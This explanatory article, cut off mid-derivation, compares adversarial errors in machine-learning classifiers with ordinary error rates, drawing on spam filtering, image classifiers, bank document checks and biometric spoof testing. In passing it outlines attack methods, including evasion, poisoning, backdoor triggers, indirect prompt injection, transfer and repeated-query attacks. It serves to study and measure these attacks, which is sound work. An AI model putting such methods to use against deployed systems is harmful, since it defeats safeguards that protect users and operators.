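# Adversarial errors in deployed machine learning systems and how they differ from ordinary error rates

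## What an error rate measures and what an adversarial input is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter labels an email as spam or legitimate, and a vision model labels a photograph with the object in it. In machine learning, a training algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its outputs fit a large collection of examples with known answers, so nobody writes the classifier's rules by hand. The resulting system makes some mistakes by accident, but someone who controls its inputs can also cause mistakes on purpose, for instance by adding a few well-chosen words to a spam email or a faint pattern to a photograph. Specialists disagree over whether these provoked mistakes are a separate reliability problem that needs its own measurement, monitoring and accountability, or whether ordinary error rates and security practice already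 cover them.

### How engineers test a classifier

The training examples themselves make a poor test, because a model can do well on them and badly on everything else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the case of image models trained on ImageNet, a dataset of millions of pictures: they are only useful if they also work on pictures outside it. So engineers hold back some labelled examples, run the finished model on them and count the wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs is the ordinary error rate:

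$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,f(x_i)\neq y_i\,]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test inputs, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is its correct label and $f(x_i)$ is the label the model gives it. The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts mistakes. Accuracy is one minus the error rate.

This number predicts performance in use only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. Statisticians call this assumption "independent and identically distributed", meaning that all examples come from the same source and no draw affects any other. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The inputs are no longer identically distributed when an attacker looks for unusual ones, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. They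 are also no longer independent, because an attacker who finds an input that causes an error can send it repeatedly. A filter with a 1% error rate can therefore be wrong about every message that one attacker sends.

The assumption may not hold in ordinary use either. In CSET's example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs will fail on a fish, even if nobody intends it to.

### Accidental and induced errors

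An induced error is a wrong output on an input that someone chose or altered to cause it. Any other wrong output is an accidental error. The same picture can produce either kind. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material". He counts the photograph as adversarial because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same photograph to catalogue groceries, the error would have been accidental.

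Researchers define an adversarial input in two ways. The narrow definition goes back to the first work on adversarial inputs to image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes inputs made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations to examples from the dataset". A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer the same. In the paper's best-known demonstration, adding a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda makes the model classify it as a gibbon with high confidence.

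The broad definition comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote. It covers any input "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The attacker can alter an existing input by any amount or create a new one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt this wording because it emphasizes that an adversary supplied the input, whatever the input looks like. The attacker does not have to succeed. Goodfellow notes that if success were part of the definition, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare models.

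From here on, "adversarial input" has the broad meaning, which includes inputs that an attacker selects as well as those an attacker designs. Much of the published measurement still uses the narrow meaning, because a slightly altered test image keeps the correct label of the original, whereas a person has to label an arbitrary new image by hand.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

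A claim that a model resists attack means little unless the attack is specified with a threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Some attackers need a particular error. Goodfellow notes that someone trying to get past face recognition into a secure building gains nothing from being mistaken for a random stranger, because the system has to mistake the intruder for a person with access.

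Knowledge comes in degrees. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish three:

- With full knowledge ("white-box"), the attacker has the model's design, its learned parameters and its training data. Testers assume this mainly to see how the system fares in the worst case.
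- With partial knowledge ("grey-box"), the attacker has some of these, perhaps the design without the parameters.
- With query-only access ("black-box"), the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with confidence scores and sometimes only the final label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Even the last of these attackers knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking an image classifier already knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels. Inputs that fool one model also tend to fool others, a property called transfer, so an attacker can train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and send those to the real target.

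What an attacker can change depends on the application. Malicious software must still do its damage after being altered to avoid detection, and a spam email must still sell the product. Gilmer and colleagues classify realistic attackers by how much of the input they can alter.

The outcome also depends on who moves first. If the attacker has to, the defender can train on the attacks and, in Goodfellow's judgement, usually wins. Once a model is deployed, the defender has already moved, and an attacker who knows the defence can design an attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack.

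### Robust accuracy

The usual measure of resistance is robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,]$$

The symbols $n$, $x_i$, $y_i$ and $f$ are as before. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, which the attacker adds to the image. $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model permits. The most widely studied choice is

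$$\Delta=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. A common limit for small images is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one by at most eight steps.

If a model correctly labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered images, its ordinary error rate is 5%. An attacker with the eight-step limit then searches for a change to each of those 950 images that makes the model mislabel it. If the search succeeds on 700 of them, only 250 of the 1,000 images are still labelled correctly, and robust accuracy is 25%. The 50 images the model originally mislabelled still count as wrong because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged. Random changes of the same size might have caused only a handful of additional errors. These results differ for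 the same model because its error rate depends on how common failing inputs are, while its robust accuracy depends on how many images have even one failing input within the attacker's limit.

Real models can show a wider gap than this. The RobustBench leaderboard, which Croce and colleagues set up, ranks models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In April 2026 it listed a conventionally trained model with 94.78% accuracy on untouched images and 0.0% under attack at the eight-step limit. The top-ranked model, trained to resist such attacks, had 93.68% accuracy on untouched images and 73.71% under attack.

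On a separate RobustBench ranking, the conventional model kept 73.46% accuracy on images with common corruptions. This ranking measures corruption robustness, which is accuracy on inputs altered by random or natural disturbances such as noise, blur or fog. Croce and colleagues average that accuracy over types and severities of disturbance, and no attacker picks the worst one for each image.

Testers cannot try every $\delta$ in $\Delta$, and computing exact robust accuracy is in general intractable. They therefore run a stated attack and report the share of inputs on which the model remains correct, which is what "robust accuracy" normally means. This share is an upper bound on the exact figure, since a better attack can lower it, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the output on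 a given input. The share of inputs that testers can certify as correct is a lower bound on exact robust accuracy, and often a very loose one.

The 0.0% figure also applies to a particular threat model, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and may adjust every pixel. It does not measure how often such attackers appear. Goodfellow, who did much to popularise the small-perturbation test, called the test a tool for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem".

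The measure is even harder to apply to language models, because the formula assumes one correct label per input and a well-defined set of permitted changes. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial research into these models, argues that the move away from simple classifiers has made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. One practical reason is that companies keep patching the models behind their query interfaces, so a second team may be unable to reproduce a result.

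### From spam filters to image classifiers

The research began with email. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004 and say that many later papers put its start a decade too late. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game against a spammer who knows how the filter scores each word. The spammer adds up to 20 words typical of legitimate mail until the message's total score drops below the threshold for spam. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 before the words were added and all 481 afterwards. A filter built to expect exactly this manipulation missed 93. Dalvi and colleagues explained that existing methods for coping with gradual change in the data were not enough because they let the inputs drift over time, but not in response to the classifier. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam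 Filters*, assumed a spammer who knew less about the filter. Against two filters trained on Hotmail messages, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through without any feedback from the filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30. Working spammers were already using such tricks, and in 2005 they began hiding their text inside images.

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial errors in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked, and they called the altered images "adversarial examples". Random noise was far less effective. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified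 correctly, whereas calculated changes about a sixteenth of that size left none classified correctly. Some altered images also caused errors in networks they were not made for. Among six small digit classifiers, one misclassified between 2% and 87% of the images made for another, depending on the pair. Biggio and others independently found a similar method the same year. The findings drew attention partly because image models were only then reaching human-level scores on some benchmarks. Goodfellow remarks that mistakes had been the norm before that, so few people were interested in another way of causing them.

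### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

Security researchers use the term "evasion" for an attack on a trained model through its inputs. The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 lists evasion as one of three families of attack on classifiers and similar predictive systems.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker uses | What the attacker is after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After deployment | Inputs to the finished model | Wrong outputs |
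| Poisoning | During training | Training data, or the model's own parameters | Wrong outputs later on, or a model too degraded to use |
| Privacy attack | After deployment | Queries to the finished model | Information about the training data or the model, up to a working copy |

The categories overlap slightly. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a trigger during training and later supplies an input containing it. For generative systems such as chatbots, Vassilev and colleagues use a separate scheme in which the attacks at the time of use are direct prompting, where the user writes the hostile text, and indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text is in material the system reads. Their glossary also defines "adversarial example" more narrowly than the broad definition, because the input must both be modified and cause an error.

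Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, and leave attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity. They therefore treat errors that an adversary induces as separate from both accidental errors and ordinary hacking. This separation follows the way researchers have divided the literature, and it does not settle whether the failures differ in kind.

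### What is in dispute

Some hold that induced errors are a separate reliability property, which an ordinary error rate cannot capture. Others regard them as ordinary errors that someone deliberately searched for. Still others treat them as a security risk to manage with controls around the model, using the same tools that protect any other system. The three groups disagree about whether ordinary accuracy predicts resistance to attack, how often people attack deployed systems and succeed, whether testing before release can bound the risk, whether operators can monitor induced errors separately, and who is responsible for an induced error.

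## The view that induced errors are a separate reliability property

Suppose a bank uses a model to check identity documents. The model may accept an expired licence that a customer uploaded without noticing the date, or a forged licence that a criminal kept adjusting until it passed. Both mistakes are false acceptances and look alike in the bank's records. People who regard induced errors as a separate reliability property accept this, but argue that the two mistakes arise so differently that the rate of one cannot be used to predict the rate of the other.

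Proponents of this view point to six differences between induced and ordinary errors. An attacker selects inputs instead of drawing them at random, repeats the ones that work, picks which mistake to cause, and can often fool several models with the same input. The attacker also reacts when the defence changes, and the model may report high confidence in its wrong answer.

### Selecting an input and repeating it

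If a model always misreads a document that turns up once in a million submissions, that document adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate. An attacker who has found the document can send it repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary use affects only how long it takes to find.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out the damage from the simplest possible search, known as the test set attack. The attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then sends that one every time. If the ordinary error rate is $r$, finding a mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average. Over $m$ inputs, the error rate under attack is then about

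$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - \frac{1}{r}}{m}$$

Goodfellow's example is an image classifier with an ordinary error rate $r$ of 2% and an attacker who may send $m$ = 10,000 images. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake, and the total error rate $\tilde{r}$ is 99.51%. Keeping $\tilde{r}$ below 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks that is out of reach for many tasks, because even a perfect classifier would get some ambiguous inputs wrong. Even at that lower rate, a longer attack would succeed, since $\tilde{r}$ approaches 100% as $m$ grows for any $r$ above zero.

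Repetition works because developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, so the same input keeps producing the same output. Adding randomness to the output gives limited protection, because the attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time and keep sending it. Letting the model decline doubtful inputs lowers $r$, but the attack still works unless $r$ reaches zero.

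How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can experiment safely. Goodfellow compares a guarded entrance with face recognition to a detector of fake images. At the entrance, each failed attempt risks arrest, so a low error rate deters intruders unless they buy a copy of the same system and practise on it at home. With the detector, someone can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones are flagged, and spread one that passes. A detector with 99% accuracy could then do harm, because passing it would make the fake more credible than if no detector existed.

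The bank's document checker shows how little of this appears in an overall error rate. Suppose it handles 1,000,000 items a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which is about 1,000 mistakes spread across blurred scans, unusual layouts and misread dates. A forger then finds one template that passes and submits it 500 times in a day. The checker now makes about 1,500 mistakes, so its error rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. The bank would see the same rise if the checker had misread blurred photographs from 500 more customers. But these 500 added errors all benefit one forger, and the checker's error rate on that forger's template is 100%.

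### Choosing which mistake to cause

Some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose the bank loses $5 in staff time when it wrongly rejects a valid document and $2,000 in fraud when it accepts a forged one. If the 1,000 scattered mistakes are all rejections, they cost $5,000 a day. Accepting the forger's 500 documents increases the number of errors by half, but it adds $1,000,000 to the daily loss, making it about 200 times as large.

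The bank could partly correct for this by weighting each error by its cost, but it would still have to guess which errors an attacker wants. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst et al., 1993) points out that an attacker's gain from a breach generally differs from the owner's loss. Some attackers want money, while others want revenge or are curious. An owner who ranks errors by expected loss may therefore guard against the wrong ones.

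The attacker's work is also harder if they need a particular mistake. As a rough estimate, Goodfellow divides the error rate by the number of possible outputs. In the image example, with ten classes, finding a chosen mistake would take about 500 tries instead of 50. In speech recognition, where the output is a whole sentence, there are so many possible outputs that trying ordinary inputs is no longer an effective attack. A document checker that answers only "valid" or "invalid" gets almost none of this protection.

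### Three definitions of risk

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gives three definitions that make the argument more precise. Each uses a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, a number for how bad the model's output $f(x)$ is when the correct answer is $y$. $D$ is the distribution from which ordinary inputs and their correct answers come.

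Expected risk is the average loss over ordinary inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell(f(x),y)$$

Worst-case risk is the largest loss on any input that could occur at all. The symbol $\sup$ means the highest value, and $\mathrm{supp}(D)$ is the set of everything $D$ can produce:

$$\sup_{(x,y)\in\mathrm{supp}(D)}\ell(f(x),y)$$

Local adversarial risk combines an average with a maximum. It draws an ordinary input $x$, takes the largest loss among the possible inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, a set written $N_\varepsilon(x)$, and averages the results:

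$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\sup_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\right]$$

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, expected risk is the ordinary error rate, and local adversarial risk is one minus robust accuracy. A model with a 5% error rate and 25% robust accuracy has an expected risk of 5% and a local adversarial risk of 75%. Its worst-case risk is 100%, because it gets at least one input wrong.

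Uesato and colleagues note that a model with low expected risk, or average loss, can still perform arbitrarily badly on a particular input, which is unacceptable where a single failure would be catastrophic. If losses have no upper limit, the average on a test set may also be a poor estimate of the true average, since a few rare, very large losses could dominate it.

Worst-case risk doesn't measure how often a model fails. With a loss of 0 or 1, it is the same for a model that fails on one input in a billion and a model that fails on half of them, so it can't help anyone choose between the two. It is also impractical to compute, because a tester would have to search every possible input and know the right answer to each, and finding those answers is the task the model was built for.

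Uesato and colleagues use local adversarial risk as a workable substitute for worst-case risk, since slightly altered inputs need no new labels. It excludes every input farther than $\varepsilon$ from its starting points. It also draws the starting input at random, whereas a forger can choose whichever document is easiest to alter. Local adversarial risk can therefore be no higher than worst-case risk.

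Goodfellow's repeated attack connects expected and worst-case risk. An attacker with one try causes an error 2% of the time, which is the classifier's expected risk. With 10,000 tries, the figure rises to 99.51%, and with more it approaches the worst-case risk of 100%. None of the three definitions includes the number of tries, although an operator can often control it by limiting queries.

Some researchers prefer a single figure. In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) argue that a worst-case definition does not suit general risk assessment because it ignores how likely each disturbance is, so they average the loss over scenarios weighted by likelihood. Their example is a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign. This method requires an estimate of the chance of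 tampering, which, unlike the chance of fog, probably depends on how well the car handles it. The method tests each kind of disturbance separately before combining the results, so the single figure still requires a separate measurement of resistance to attack.

### Goodfellow's dissent from his co-authors

The 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues contains an open disagreement on this point. Its main text ties security closely to ordinary errors. According to that text, readers should assume that a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the error rate on an ordinary test set, and a classifier that is wrong over a larger volume of the input space (all the inputs someone could submit) should only be easier to attack.

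Goodfellow, one of the five authors, takes a different view in a separate subsection that he signed. He writes that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. For ordinary use, he considers how often errors occur. For security, he asks whether the errors are easy to find, whether many models share them, and whether an attacker can repeat them reliably.

His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack he helped devise. It calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's loss, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that does. Each starting image yields one altered image, and together these altered images occupy zero volume in the input space. Most undefended models still get them wrong with very high probability, and an attacker can exploit these errors because they are so predictable.

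Suppose one model fails on a thousand kinds of document, but each kind takes a million attempts to find and works only once. Another model fails on only one kind, but a free tool can find it in a second, and it also fools a competitor's model. The second model does better if we count errors, but the first does much better by Goodfellow's criteria.

Goodfellow still considers ordinary accuracy important. He thinks it is too optimistic in most cases to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He recommends that developers estimate the mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs they will face and choose a model accordingly. He cites an evaluation that compared a conventional model with one trained to resist attack. The resistant model made more errors on ordinary images, so it was the better choice only if attackers using the assumed method were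 present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold applies to one pair of models and one kind of attack, but calculating such a threshold requires each model's error rate both with and without an attacker.

### When several models fail together

Engineers often protect a system by adding another check. Suppose the bank buys a second model, and each of the two misses 1% of forgeries. It is tempting to multiply the figures and conclude that both will miss only 0.01%. The general rule for models A and B is

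$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses})\times P(\text{B misses, given that A missed})$$

Multiplying 1% by 1% is correct only if the misses are independent, so that a forgery which has fooled A is no more likely than any other to fool B. Transfer breaks this assumption. If 60% of the forgeries that fool A also fool B, the sum becomes

$$0.01\times 0.60 = 0.006$$

or 0.6%. Out of 10,000 forgeries, 60 now pass both checks instead of 1. The bank expected its second model to catch 99% of what the first one missed, and it catches 40%. A forger who tries one forgery after another needs about 167 attempts on average to get past both, compared with 10,000 if the misses were independent. Once one has passed, the forger can submit it again.

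The 60% is an assumption for this example. Szegedy and colleagues found that real rates varied widely between pairs of digit classifiers. Uesato and colleagues caution that transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are, so a bank that bought models with different designs and training data might do much better than one that bought near-copies. The rate also has to be measured for each pair, because it can't be inferred from either model's own error rate.

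The same problem affects layered protection in general. *Defense in Depth* (2019) analyses stacked defences, first assuming that they are independent and then dropping that assumption. If the defences share weaknesses, the owner needs more of them, or better ones, to reach the same level of risk. Shared failures can also occur without an attacker. Littlewood and colleagues describe independence between separately written versions of a program as unattainable in practice, although deliberately varied development could in principle do even better than independence. An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for shared weaknesses. Accidental inputs reach these weaknesses only by chance, while a forger who knows about both models can keep only the forgeries that fool both.

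### Errors the model is sure of

Many classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, and operators use it to decide which cases a person should review. The bank might send every document with a score below 95% to its staff. This catches accidental errors if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, warn that image classifiers often report high confidence on blatant errors, so operators cannot protect themselves by trusting only high-confidence answers. They give the example of a home assistant that detects what seems to be a request from its owner to send someone a private message. The assistant can ask for confirmation when its confidence in the name is low, but if it has high confidence in the wrong name, the message goes to the wrong person.

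Confident errors are a bigger problem when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who can see the score can submit only the forgeries that meet the bank's threshold, so human reviewers never see them. The bank's tests may correctly show that 95% confidence means few mistakes, but only for ordinary documents, which nobody selected for their scores.

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest built around this kind of failure. Each defending model had to label pictures as a bird or a bicycle and could decline to answer on any picture an attacker sent. A single confident mistake on a picture that human judges unanimously found clear would defeat the model. It also had to label 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it could not win by declining everything. The designers noted that a model that never made confident mistakes would protect people against accidents as well as attacks.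 Confident errors also occur without an attacker, so induced errors differ from ordinary ones in degree.

### Attackers who change their methods

An attacker who meets a new defence will look for a way around it, whereas fog does not get thicker because an engineer has improved a car's fog detection. Goodfellow shows how quickly this can start. A model could defeat his repeated attack by storing every input it has seen and refusing to answer when one comes back. The attacker could then add a little noise to each copy. If the defender refused near-copies as well, the attacker could make larger changes. The attacker changes the model's inputs each time because the defence has stopped the previous attack.

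Reliability engineers describe a system's normal workload with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. Littlewood and colleagues argue that attacks on a system never have a fixed profile. Attackers abandon methods that stop working, learn from their own failures and from one another, and sometimes invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined. An attack that had practically zero probability when the system was tested can be common a month later.

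Protection against known attacks may not carry over to new ones. Brown and colleagues note that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not stop someone who slightly rotates the image. For the bank, a low error rate on last year's forgeries is good evidence about forgers who have not changed their methods, but weaker evidence about those who have.

### The precedent in dependability engineering

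Dependability engineers, who study how to keep system failures from becoming more frequent or severe than users can accept, faced a similar question about computer security long before anyone attacked image classifiers. A standard measure of reliability is the probability that a system will run for a stated time without failing. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues asked whether a similar measure could work for deliberate breaches and found that time was the wrong variable. A system that nobody attacks may run for years without a breach, but that is no evidence that it could withstand an attack.

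They proposed to measure the attacker's effort instead. Effort combines money, time, skill and experience, and it includes work that the owner never sees, such as practising on a different system. If $E$ is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, the security of the system is

$$R(e)=P(E>e)$$

which is the probability that it withstands an attack costing $e$. A value of 0.9 at 100 hours would mean a 90% chance of surviving an attacker who puts in 100 hours of work. To turn this into a chance of a breach per year, the owner would also need to know how much effort attackers spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could model accidental and intentional breaches as one process without that information. They thought existing reliability methods could handle the accidental ones.

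The 1993 paper also describes the forged template in general terms. After the first breach, some weaknesses let an attacker cause many more with little extra effort, so breaches arrive in clusters. In reliability engineering, failures from a fault left in place follow a particularly simple statistical pattern, but the authors did not expect security breaches to follow such a simple pattern.

This precedent supports having a separate measure but doesn't fully provide one. It was presented as tentative and ended with a long list of open questions. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed it with two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward. By 2004 specialists had still not agreed on how to measure dependability and security, according to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis,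 Laprie and colleagues.

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error. They divide human-made faults into malicious ones, which someone introduces in order to cause harm, and non-malicious ones, such as mistakes and bad decisions. They ask developers to specify how frequent and how severe failures may be for each class of fault the system should withstand. A bank that followed this advice would need separate limits for failures caused by blurred scans and by forgeries, rather than one acceptable error rate for its document checker.

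The same classification also partly supports the opposing view. An attack usually succeeds only because the system already has a vulnerability, and Avižienis and colleagues note that this is typically an ordinary software flaw that a developer introduced by mistake. They compare an intrusion to radiation that gets into a computer because it lacks shielding. On this account, the malice lies in how someone uses the flaw, and removing the flaw would prevent both accidents and attacks. They treat dependability and security as overlapping parts of one subject that includes separate requirements.

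### Two acceptance rates in biometrics

Fingerprint and face recognition offer a closer precedent, because these systems classify inputs and manufacturers already report accidental and induced errors separately. The false acceptance rate measures how often the system mistakes one person for another who happens to have similar features. The spoof acceptance rate measures how often it accepts a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a gelatine copy of a fingerprint.

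Testers used to call comparisons between different people "impostor trials". The name changed because these trials "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors", according to a note from the international vocabulary reproduced in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Nobody in these trials is trying to pass as someone else. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies biometric products, therefore defines a separate rate for attacks, and in 2021 it added limits of 15% and 7% for two levels of certification.

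The requirements for Android phones show how far apart the two numbers can be. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* divides face, iris and fingerprint systems into three classes:

| Class | False acceptance rate | Spoof acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (formerly "strong") | 1 in 50,000 | 0–7% |
| 2 (formerly "weak") | 1 in 50,000 | 7–20% |
| 1 (formerly "convenience") | 1 in 50,000 | 20–30% |

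The ordinary false acceptance rate is the same in every row, so a buyer cannot use it to judge which phone is harder to fool. Even in the top class, the permitted spoof rate is up to 3,500 times the false acceptance rate. The class also affects how often the phone must ask for a PIN or password. With a Class 3 system, the phone may go up to 72 hours without asking, while with the others it may go up to 24 hours and must also ask after four idle hours or three failed attempts.

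According to SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security*, the Android team added the new measures because the older ones did not account for an active attacker. To simulate one, testers first move a fake face around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the position that unlocks it most reliably, then count successes from that position. The result is neither a random sample nor a true worst case, and it covers only copies of the owner's face or finger. The team acknowledges that other attacks, such as specially designed light patterns, might work in future.

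ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for these tests, explains why ordinary methods do not work for fakes. Ordinary error rates should change little if testers recruit a different group of representative people, but fakes have no comparable population. Testers could easily define tens of thousands of types of false fingerprint by varying the material, age, thickness and moisture. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of trials, and the results would still not apply to the next new material.

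ISO/IEC also gives an example in which the system with the better average is less secure. Testers try ten types of fake on two systems. One system detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The other detects 85% of every type. An attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat the first system every time, so a security analyst would prefer the second. If the operator can keep the tenth type out, the first system is better. A single spoof acceptance rate would not show that a system is weak against one type of fake, which is why Android also limits the rate for each type to 40%.

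The biometrics industry has shown that manufacturers can measure induced errors separately and that regular reporting is practical, but it has not settled what the limits should be. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that a 7% limit is far too lenient for a class described as strong and should be closer to 1%. The tests also cover a narrow task with a fairly short list of physical tricks. Spam and content filters face a much wider range of hostile inputs, so a useful standard test may be harder to design for them.

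### The objection that ordinary errors also cluster

Critics can reply that accidental errors also cluster. A smudged scanner spoils every page that passes through it. A filter that misjudges a legitimate email sent to many people will make the same error many times. Avižienis and colleagues mention a burst of electromagnetic radiation that causes errors in several components at once.

The document checker can produce the same pattern of errors without a forger. Suppose a government issues a new licence design that makes up 0.05% of the bank's traffic, and the model always gets it wrong. That causes 500 identical errors a day, as many as the forger caused. An analyst who looked only at how the errors cluster and repeat could not tell the two cases apart.

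One difference is that ordinary testing can find the new licence but not a template that the forger has not yet made. A random sample of 100,000 recent documents would contain about 50 of the new licences. But this reply fails if the government introduced the design after the test, because the sample would then have missed both. Littlewood and colleagues raised much the same doubt about their own argument, calling the distinction between an inventive attacker and perverse nature "rather subtle" because in both cases the owner sees inputs that nobody had anticipated.

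Induced errors still differ from ordinary ones in how the model's failures affect the inputs it receives. People apply for the new licence for reasons unrelated to the bank's model. They complain when the bank turns them away, and the errors stop once the bank corrects the model. The forger sends more copies because the template works, has every reason to keep quiet, and switches to another template when the bank blocks the first. The objection therefore defeats any claim that repetition or clustering alone marks an induced error, but it does not answer the stronger claim that an attacker's inputs depend on where the model fails. An error rate cannot include this dependence if it is measured on inputs that nobody chose to exploit the model's failures.

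## The view that induced errors are ordinary errors that someone went looking for

Some researchers hold that a model has a single set of inputs it gets wrong, which people can reach by accident or by searching, so an attack is not a separate kind of failure. A forged licence that fools a bank's model, for example, would fool it no matter who submitted it or why. The forger found a weakness that was already there, and an honest customer with a faulty scanner could in principle have produced the same image. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the errors adversaries find by optimisation "are still just errors", and that developers should remove them if they can.

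*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes a detailed mathematical case for this view. Few researchers were surprised that image classifiers make many mistakes on photographs with random noise, but many were surprised that tiny calculated changes also cause mistakes, and this discovery led to hundreds of papers on defences. Ford and colleagues examined how close to a photograph the calculated errors should be, given how often the same classifier fails in noise, and found them at about the distance that a very simple model would predict.

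### One set of errors, measured in two ways

The argument starts from the error set $E$, the set of all possible inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Ford and colleagues assume that noise or a small alteration doesn't change a photograph's correct label, so an altered photograph belongs to $E$ whenever the model gives it any other label.

Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness both describe this set:

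$$\text{corruption robustness}=P_{x\sim q}\,[\,x\notin E\,]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness}=P_{x\sim p}\,[\,d(x,E)>\varepsilon\,]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of natural images, $q$ is the distribution of the same images after a random disturbance, and $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. Corruption robustness is the chance that a randomly disturbed image falls outside the error set $E$, so it depends on the volume of $E$, weighted by how likely each disturbance is. Adversarial robustness is the chance that a natural image lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from any error, so it depends on distance. Distance here is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

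A set's volume does not in general determine its distance from a given point, since a small set can be nearby and a large one far away. Ford and colleagues therefore had to show that volume nearly determines distance for image classifiers.

### From an error rate to a distance

The argument begins with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and chooses between two labels by whether the total passes a threshold. The boundary between the labels is therefore flat. For noisy copies of a correctly labelled photograph $x_0$, the error set is everything on the far side of that boundary, a region called a half-space.

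Gaussian noise changes each pixel value by an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate under this noise, $\mu$, determines the distance $d$ from $x_0$ to the boundary.

1. Let $u$ be the direction that leads straight from $x_0$ to the boundary, written as a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. Let $z$ be the noise.
2. Only movement along $u$ brings the image closer to the boundary. The noise moves it by $u\cdot z$ in that direction, which is a weighted sum of independent bell-curve numbers. Because the squared weights add up to 1, this sum also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
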